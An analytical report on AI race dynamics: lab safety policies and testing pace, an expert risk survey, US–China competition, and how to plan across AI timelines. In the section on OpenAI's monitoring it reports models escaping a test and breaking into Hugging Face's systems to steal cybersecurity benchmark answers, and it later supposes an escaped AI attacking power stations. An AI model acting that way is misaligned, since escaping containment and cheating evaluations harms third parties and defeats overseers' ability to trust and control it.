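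Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it can still pause. But a promise gives the public little protection if the company withdraws it when it may soon become expensive to keep.

### Has testing become shorter?

The best-known evidence of rushed testing is from April 2025. According to All Global News, the Financial Times reported that testers had less than a week to check a forthcoming major OpenAI model, much less time than for earlier ones. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, but these may well be the same reports rather than separate evidence.

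Less time does not always mean less testing. OpenAI has built automated tests to keep up with its faster releases, and a computer can check for a known danger overnight, where the same check once took people weeks. A week of testing is much more worrying when testers are looking for dangers nobody has thought of, because they need time to try things and follow up odd results.

Companies also have far more to test. Tech Brew (2026) counted more than 20 OpenAI model updates in the year to February 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks. If each had received a three-month review, about five reviews would have been running at once. Many updates are small and don't need a review that long, but a busy schedule can still shorten testing even if no manager decides to take more risk.

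In October 2024, by contrast, Anthropic changed its policy to require a full evaluation every six months instead of every three. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it wanted to avoid rushed work, and does not mention rivals as a reason. It also admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for finding out what a model can do. The longer interval gives a dangerous ability more time to go unnoticed, but each evaluation should be better.

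OpenAI's monitoring before July 2026 is a more serious case. That summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. The narrower monitoring saved resources but carried a risk that OpenAI now considers too high. The published account does not show whether rivals influenced the decision, since OpenAI could have misjudged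 which runs were dangerous.

### Delays despite competition

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. Each of the two leading companies has since done so, at least briefly.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August it said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve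 the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

These delays are significant to someone who thinks two years remain, because six weeks is nearly 6% of that time and two weeks is about 2%. They show that a company can slow down a little without an agreement, but not that it could stop for a year, which might make it fall behind the leaders.

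They also did not take either company out of the race. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after describing its pause, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also describes stronger safeguards for release. By 9 September Nolan was calling Astra the most capable model OpenAI had released. A month may have been enough to add good safeguards, but it left little time for unexpected problems to appear.

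OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that same week that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. He favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Later in September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full safety cases, like those in aviation.

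### What 272 experts expect from competition

Outside experts take the danger seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a three-round Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers, and can then change their own. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and use AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

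The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, first if companies and governments added no new safeguards and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
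| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition tied with three other risks for the highest severity. The experts estimated that safeguards would reduce its chance of catastrophe by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other three. They may therefore think that racing is one of the easier large risks to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues did not define the safeguards in detail, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

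The 16.6% covers events far less severe than extinction. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and one very bad cyberattack might cause losses that large. The 95% confidence interval, 12.0% to 21.6%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, not how accurate that opinion is. The categories overlap, because a rushed release could do its damage through a cyberattack.

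Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. When the whole panel chose their three greatest worries, competition did not make the top five. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results. The study is good evidence that specialists expect racing to cause harm, but it offers no direct evidence that a particular company has cut a particular test.

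### What caused each decision?

A company might release a model early because its leaders expect superintelligence soon, because a rival is about to take its customers, because investors want growth, or because the leaders think the model is safe. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies from the early release alone, but its timing and the company's internal documents could help identify the cause.

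| Possible cause | When haste should increase | What internal documents should show |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a short deadline | After forecasts shorten, especially for models used in AI research | Managers cite dates for automated research |
| Ordinary commercial rivalry | Around a competitor's launch, even for products unrelated to superintelligence | Managers discuss customers and market share |
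| Investor pressure | Before fundraising, a share listing or financial results | Managers discuss revenue targets or valuation |
| Honest disagreement about risk | At no particular time, and even without a rival | Staff wrote a low risk estimate before managers chose the launch date |

The public evidence fits several of these explanations. Alongside its model updates, OpenAI added shopping, an app marketplace and advertising within a year. It doesn't need those to reach superintelligence, so ordinary commerce explains at least part of its pace. Anthropic weakened its pause promise four months before it filed for a share listing, and it announced the six-week delay after its shares had begun trading. The listing alone therefore does not explain its conduct, though private investors could have pressed for growth earlier.

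Honest disagreement is also plausible. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could have continued with them without ignoring the evidence. METR's agreement is less reassuring about the stronger models that Mills's sources describe. Competition could also contribute to honest disagreement, because someone whose job depends on a launch may sincerely come to believe it is safe.

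The evidence that short deadlines make companies reckless is weaker than the evidence about rivalry. Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, and late that month both Amodei and Sam Altman called for more caution. Amodei's main reason was that recursive self-improvement might be close. In his statements and the six-week delay, at least, a shorter timeline coincided with slowing down, but it may have had the opposite effect on decisions that neither company has made public.

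Rivals' responses to Anthropic's delay could also help show whether competition has made them take more risk. If they use the extra weeks to test their own models for longer, they had probably been rushing partly for fear of Anthropic. If they launch earlier than planned to get ahead, that would suggest that they value a lead more than the extra safety. Outsiders would need both the actual and planned launch dates to judge either case, and companies rarely publish the planned ones.

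### The case for staying in the race

AI companies have a serious defence, which is that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it is better for careful people to be among the leaders. There they can study the most capable models, show that precautions are affordable and influence the law. A company that stopped would lose the money, chips and staff it needs for this. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also hope more powerful models will help them work out how to make later ones safe, which gives them another reason to stay close to the frontier.

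Anthropic wanted its 2023 policy to be an example to others, and OpenAI published the first version of its own framework three months later. Anthropic's policy may have influenced OpenAI's, but the timing doesn't prove it. The law now requires some of what the companies first did voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Leading companies' experience probably helped lawmakers write workable rules, though it may also have helped the companies get rules that were acceptable to them.

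Staff at leading companies have political influence too. In July more than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. Governments would probably have paid less attention to the letter if everyone who signed it had already resigned.

But a leading company can also lower standards by example. When Anthropic, the company best known for caution, gave up its promise to pause, it gave others an excuse not to make one. Mowshowitz summarises many outsiders' reaction as asking why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

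Coxon's criticism raises a deeper problem. If several companies race because each thinks it is the most careful, at most one can be right, and together they make the race faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 30% chance. If the careful company joins the race and wins half the time, the average risk falls from 30% to 25%. Joining is worth it unless it makes everyone hurry enough to raise the risk by five percentage points. The careful company's leaders can judge their own precautions more easily than how much they speed up everyone else.

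The defence would be more convincing if the companies said what would make them stop. The argument for staying in the race applies as well at a 50% risk of disaster as at 5%, as long as the rival looks worse. Anthropic has partly answered this by promising to delay if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. OpenAI's demand for safety documentation could also become a partial answer if the company publishes a standard that a training run can fail.

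### Competition law

Companies that wanted to coordinate on safety would also have to consider competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Felstead explains that American antitrust law could treat some safety agreements as restrictions on output, a division of the market or an exchange of sensitive commercial information. Even if a court would allow an agreement, the chance of an investigation may deter companies from making it.

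The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They could test one another's models, report dangerous incidents, share safety methods, pool computing power for safety work or set common standards. OpenAI and Anthropic already tested each other's models in 2025, and six large companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an arrangement for sharing information. A joint promise to pause is legally harder because the companies would be agreeing to delay the products on which they compete.

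A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the society's defense that price competition would lead to unsafe work. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would be limiting a specific danger, but they would not be certain to win.

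In 2024 American regulators also withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had published in 2000. That year Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead proposes new guidance or legislation to protect genuine safety work. This protection would need limits so that companies could not use it to fix prices or keep out smaller rivals.

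Any company may test a model for longer, hold it back or publish its safety methods without asking a rival, so competition law cannot explain why a company would shorten its own tests. The law matters most for delays too long for one company to bear alone. Fortune reported in July that the companies want government-backed guidance, with the same rules for everyone and a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Companies that obeyed such rules would be following the law, so they would have much less reason to fear that regulators would treat them as a cartel.

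## Are the United States and China racing for the same prize?

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that even if American rules bound every American AI company, Chinese companies could carry on. Some of these opponents think far more than market share is at stake, because they believe the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as enough for "complete world domination". If they are right, coming second is worth very little, and if AI research will be automated within two years, which country dominates the world will also be decided in that time.

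Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly automate AI research by about 2027, and that the leading country would then pull further ahead as its AIs improved themselves. In his account, that country would use the resulting scientific advances to build weapons and grow richer, leaving its rival unable to respond. He argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours.

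The argument fails if any part of it fails. A country could lead in research but lose its secrets to spies, or take too long to build anything with its discoveries.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The clearest American advantage is in computing power. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power surveyed and China had 15%. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the fivefold gap put China about a year behind on this measure.

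American policy on chip exports has alternated between loosening and tightening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Washington allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions. But *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the licensed chips were still not reaching China. The United States tightened its export limits again in November.

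China has the advantage in electricity. The technology writer Dan Wang writes in his *2025 letter* that China had a third of America's generating capacity in 2000 and more than two and a half times as much in 2024. A country can't train the best models without enough good chips, even if it has plenty of power, but if China gets the chips, it will be able to plug them in sooner than the United States.

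The gap between released American and Chinese models is small. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Chinese models, launched around the Lunar New Year, that came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Wang also says China is behind, but not by years.

These comparisons probably understate the American lead, because American companies have not released their strongest models, which they use for their own research. A gap of a few percent can also hide a large difference in ability on a test where every good model scores close to full marks. The lead seems likely to be some months rather than several years.

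### Theft and distillation

A rival can shorten even a long lead by stealing the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, and its security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

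Stealing the leader's model weights would not make the two countries equal. With a fifth of the leader's chips, the country that stole them could run only about a fifth as many copies, and the number of copies matters a great deal once AI does the research. The stolen model would also fall behind. If the leader were improving its AI ten times as fast as before, a month-old copy would be behind by what used to be ten months of progress.

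Training methods are harder to protect, because a researcher can remember an important idea and take it elsewhere. Wang notes that a large share of the researchers at top American laboratories earned degrees at Chinese universities. Many prefer to stay in the United States, but some may go home. He cites Qian Xuesen, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who built missiles for China after the United States deported him early in the Cold War. Driving out Chinese scientists to protect American secrets could spread those secrets faster.

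Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It requires access to the stronger model, often through many accounts, but no break-in. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation helps explain how followers can stay close to the frontier cheaply, but it works only on models that outsiders can use. A company that kept its best automated AI researcher private would block distillation at the stage where Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the lead growing. Theft would still be possible, so security matters more to his argument than the gap on public benchmarks does.

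### What self-improvement would do to the gap

Suppose one country reaches automated AI research six months before the other, and its progress then becomes ten times as fast. By the time the second country reaches the same point, the first has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If the second country then speeds up equally, it stays six months behind, and that gap still amounts to five years of progress at the old pace.

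| Head start | Gap if progress doesn't speed up | Gap if progress doubles | Gap if progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

Only the bottom right figure reaches the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison. It requires a two-year head start, which the United States does not appear to have, and a tenfold acceleration that lasts long enough to use that lead.

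The gap could be larger than the table shows if the second country had fewer chips. If it managed only a fourfold speed-up, a five-year gap would grow to eight years after another six months. But if self-improvement stopped after five years' worth of gains, the gap would close, because the follower would reach the same limit six months after the leader. People who expect a long intelligence explosion therefore have much more reason to fear second place than people who expect a short one.

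### Turning better AI into power

A country that is first to design a new weapon can lose its lead if it is slower to manufacture it. Suppose the leading country designs a new kind of drone and needs two years to build it in large numbers. If a rival gets an equally good design six months later but has better factories and needs only 18 months, both countries field the drone at the same time. China could plausibly be that rival. Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI plan, thinks the United States is probably behind in many important areas of robotics. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, he expects American robots to be smarter but Chinese ones to be stronger and more durable, because China makes better motors and batteries.

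Cyberattacks don't need factories, so a leader could turn better AI into the ability to carry them out within weeks. Wang mentions the possibility of a superintelligence crippling a rival's command systems. Such an attack is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to matter militarily, but it would have to work the first time, because the victim would then disconnect and repair its systems.

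The economic route is slower. In a hypothetical case where two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 5%, the first would be about 8.5 times as large as the second after ten years. But if the second adopted the same technology after six months and then also grew at 30%, it would end the decade only about 10% smaller. Economic dominance therefore depends on keeping the technology from the rival for years, which open models and spies make difficult.

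### A rival with nuclear weapons

China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq had none in 1991. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

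A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. If a rival had 300 launchers and an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, three would survive on average, and the attack would have only a 5% chance of destroying them all. Three surviving missiles could destroy three cities. This assumes that the launchers fail independently. But a single flaw in the system that sends the launch order could disable all of them at once, which is why a cyberattack worries people more than the search for submarines.

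A state that believes superintelligence would give a decisive advantage also has a reason to attack before its rival builds it. Rendall and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely for now, since policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither country would lightly strike a nuclear power over its data centres. But they think the danger would grow if one side could see the other's AI entering an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger because the two countries might fight over it for other reasons.

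War is one of three dangers in their paper. The others are that the United States could lose the race, or that the AI could escape human control and neither country would win. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, just as some Americans during the Cold War said they would rather be "dead than Red".

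Aschenbrenner also worried about safety, and wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States spend some of its time on extra alignment work. But months spent on safety can't also be used to secure dominance. A country that spends four months of a six-month lead on safety has two months left, and by the table above, that is a gap of at most 20 months even with a tenfold acceleration. Rendall and colleagues add that he took for granted that Washington would want to use its lead this way and that China would wait.

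China could prevent American dominance without matching the United States, as long as it kept its nuclear deterrent working and followed closely enough to copy. A lead of a few months therefore probably would not give the United States a decisive advantage, though it could. Wang similarly sees no obvious reason why the United States would keep a monopoly on superintelligence unless its advantage were decisive immediately, since it could not keep one on the atomic bomb.

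### What each government says it wants

American officials talk about AI as a race to win. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The White House titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, and in it President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

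Despite its title, much of the plan deals with factories, data centres, workers and the adoption of AI by businesses. A country could do all of that without believing in superintelligence. The commission's proposal is much closer to Aschenbrenner's, but it was only a recommendation.

China's State Council published its own plan, "AI Plus", in August 2025. Its targets are for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields such as science, industry and public services. Wang advises taking such targets seriously but not literally. An older plan, from 2017, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so Beijing also wants to lead. But its targets measure how widely people use AI, and none sets a date for superintelligence.

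Chinese companies mostly seem to have similar priorities. Wang finds them more interested in putting AI into robots and production lines than in building superintelligence. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) compares public statements by AI leaders in both countries. Every date the Americans gave for powerful AI fell within a decade, while the Chinese gave no dates. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng treats other countries as the decisive battleground and wants China to win them over with open-source models and low prices. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the competition in two years would have little reason to care who supplied AI to other countries in the meantime.

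Some Chinese companies also appear to want the same prize as American ones. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim. A secret state programme would not appear in published plans either. And China may emphasise factories partly because it lacks the chips to do anything else, so its priorities could change if it got more.

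The two aims may also be less separate than they look. If physical capacity limits what a country can do with superintelligence, then a country that has spent ten years putting AI into its factories will be better placed to use it, even if it never meant to race. Wang notes that some researchers think AI with a body is the real path to superintelligence. The published evidence still supports Rendall and colleagues' conclusion that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

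### How Washington came to see a race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American view to three beliefs that spread among officials after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. These beliefs led to the strategy of stopping China from doing so.

That strategy depends on short timelines. Export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to invent their own chips, which would be a serious drawback over twenty years but hardly matters if the contest ends in two. Wang uses this reasoning to help explain the controls the Biden administration introduced in October 2022. But ChatGPT came out a month later, so the wave of concern that Transformer describes cannot have caused the original controls, though it may have encouraged officials to tighten them.

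Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, concludes in *The most dangerous fiction* that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Rendall and colleagues, some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from government support and light regulation.

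The story of a race between the United States and China could be true even if it began with Americans, who might have noticed a real danger before Chinese officials discussed it in public. The story can also come true because people believe it. If Beijing concludes that Washington is racing for permanent dominance, it will have a good reason to start racing too.

Wang prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", because AI has no clear end point and no prize for finishing first. To him, winning would include having good models, as well as electricity, manufacturing, and companies and workers who know how to use AI. This view fits what is known about China's plans better than the idea of a race does. It is a weaker reply to someone who expects a long intelligence explosion, and who therefore thinks that there is a finish line and that a country busy improving its factories will not see it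 coming. Wang answers that China is too close behind for one country to cross that line alone. His answer would weaken if unreleased American models moved years ahead.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's weapons before. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The fear was reasonable, but in early 1942, a few months before the Manhattan Project began, the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war and gave up control of the research. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, then left. Almost everyone else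 stayed, and they tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

The second scare began in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories made missiles like sausages. By September 1961, photographs from spy satellites had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

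In both cases the programme continued after the fear that had justified it had passed. The missile gap is the closer match to AI, because a rival's boasts and the interests of people at home both pushed the estimates up. But Americans have also underestimated a rival. The CIA thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviets tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. These cases are a reason to check estimates of a rival, which can be too low as well as too high.

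AI differs from both cases in three ways. First, Germany was barely trying to build a bomb, whereas Chinese companies release strong AI models that anyone can test. The doubt is about what China is aiming for. Second, a false fear about AI could last much longer than one about missiles, which satellites could count, settling the argument within a year or so. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its chips are training a superintelligence or running a shopping app. Third, a nuclear bomb does not improve itself or pursue its own aims. An unnecessary race to build one was expensive and dangerous, but it did not carry the risk that the weapon would take control from the winner.

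### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their May talks in Beijing produced no signed agreement, according to Stan. When Xi visited Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports. Xi urged safeguards at the same summit, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

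By the end of the visit, both governments had announced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. So the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" isn't evidence that the two governments are negotiating about machines that outperform people.

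Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the next meeting on 10 November. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

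Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, just after the United States tightened its limits on chip exports. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. He also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

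The most specific result concerns weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's account that both leaders want humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. This goes further than Xi's November 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The commitment could cover both an officer who studies each target for ten minutes and one who approves a hundred targets with a single click.

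None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Whether a limit would be better than trying to win is a separate question. The alert channel could still reduce the danger of war. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing might take it for an attack by Washington, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. The warning would work only if Washington admitted that it had lost control of its own AI and Beijing believed it.

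## Should people plan for the shortest deadline?

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2028. Although this is less likely than not, it may be right to spend a lot of time preparing for it if the researcher could do much more good in that case. Leverage is the usual term for how much a unit of work changes the outcome if a given timeline turns out to be true. The value of preparing for a date depends on its probability multiplied by its leverage.

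### The case for preparing for an early arrival

If superintelligence arrives in 2027, few people will have had time to prepare for it. If it arrives in 2040, governments, universities and charities will probably have worked on the problem for years, and one more researcher will add less.

The danger may also be greater if AI arrives early. An early arrival probably means a faster one, with unprepared institutions and little time to correct mistakes, so good work could remove more risk. This supports planning for the shortest deadline only if people can reduce the risk. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain in 2027 whatever anyone does should put more effort into preparing for later dates, when the work has a better chance of success.

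Near events are also easier to plan for. In 2027 the leading companies, the American president and the basic design of AI systems will probably be the same as now, so a researcher can test a safety method on models much like the ones it will have to work on. Planning for 2040 is harder because nobody knows which company, or even which country, will lead then.

One commenter on Toby Ord's "Broad Timelines" argues that most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter puts the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives soon. A tool that catches a misbehaving AI in 2027 could still help in 2035, but a programme for schoolchildren who will become researchers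 in 2034 would not help in 2027.

Another commenter thought such work might do more than a little harm if timelines are long, because AI companies use the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon to justify pushing the technology forward. That is a fair objection to building more powerful AI in the name of safety, but it doesn't apply to most safety research.

### What longer timelines allow

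Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts that short timelines are neglected and dangerous, but argues that these points leave out what people could do with more time.

They could gather more resources. A footnote to the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, puts the past growth of the effective altruism movement, which funds and staffs much of AI safety, at 10–20% a year in people and 24% a year in money, excluding funds from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At 10% a year, resources would roughly double between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035. At 24%, they would grow more than fivefold. People would also understand the problem better. Some of the dangers that now worry researchers, such as coups carried out with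 AI, have had detailed public analysis for only a few years.

These advantages matter more to some people than to others. An experienced safety researcher can start useful work tomorrow, but a funder can't spend billions of dollars well in a year, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. Forethought therefore thinks that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover should lean towards short timelines, and that funders should plan for something closer to 2035.

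Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good, and that may depend on when AI arrives. Mia and Will, who made the estimates, each guessed four probabilities for a world without an AI takeover and multiplied them to estimate the value of the future, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable.

| | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
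| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think and cooperate well enough to act on those values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

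Only the ratios matter for comparing dates, so it makes no difference here that Mia's future is four or five times as valuable as Will's in 2027. Avoiding a takeover in 2035 is worth 1.29 times as much as avoiding one in 2027 on Mia's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on Will's. So cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

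The estimate for 2045 is lower mainly because China is more likely to lead by then, and both expect power to be more concentrated if it does. (Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, but 2035 still comes out ahead.)

These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values, which are the hardest to estimate, and Forethought admits that it could easily have ranked 2027 first if it had made the estimates on a different day. Still, comparing timelines only by how much risk people can remove leaves out half the calculation.

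Forethought tentatively favours planning for timelines of more than ten years when the work aims to improve a future without an AI takeover. Such work helps only if people keep control of AI, which Forethought considers more likely if AI arrives later.

### Ord's case for a spread of dates

Ord thinks most people should not choose between short and long timelines. He divides Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by American presidential terms. It gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

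People shouldn't pick whichever date suits them just because the timing is uncertain. In Forethought's published version of the essay, Ord compares a minister who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because experts consider that possible too. Waiting for certainty is no better, since it may come only when AI has arrived.

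Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for an early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond preparing for one and are now betting on it. Tsvi makes a similar complaint in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, saying that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

If transformative AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. Ord notes that by 2035, today's leading AI companies may have gone bust, China may make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. People who take that possibility seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs the AI companies now.

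His own example is writing a book, which he reckons takes about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is still the better choice if, before that discount, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick project.

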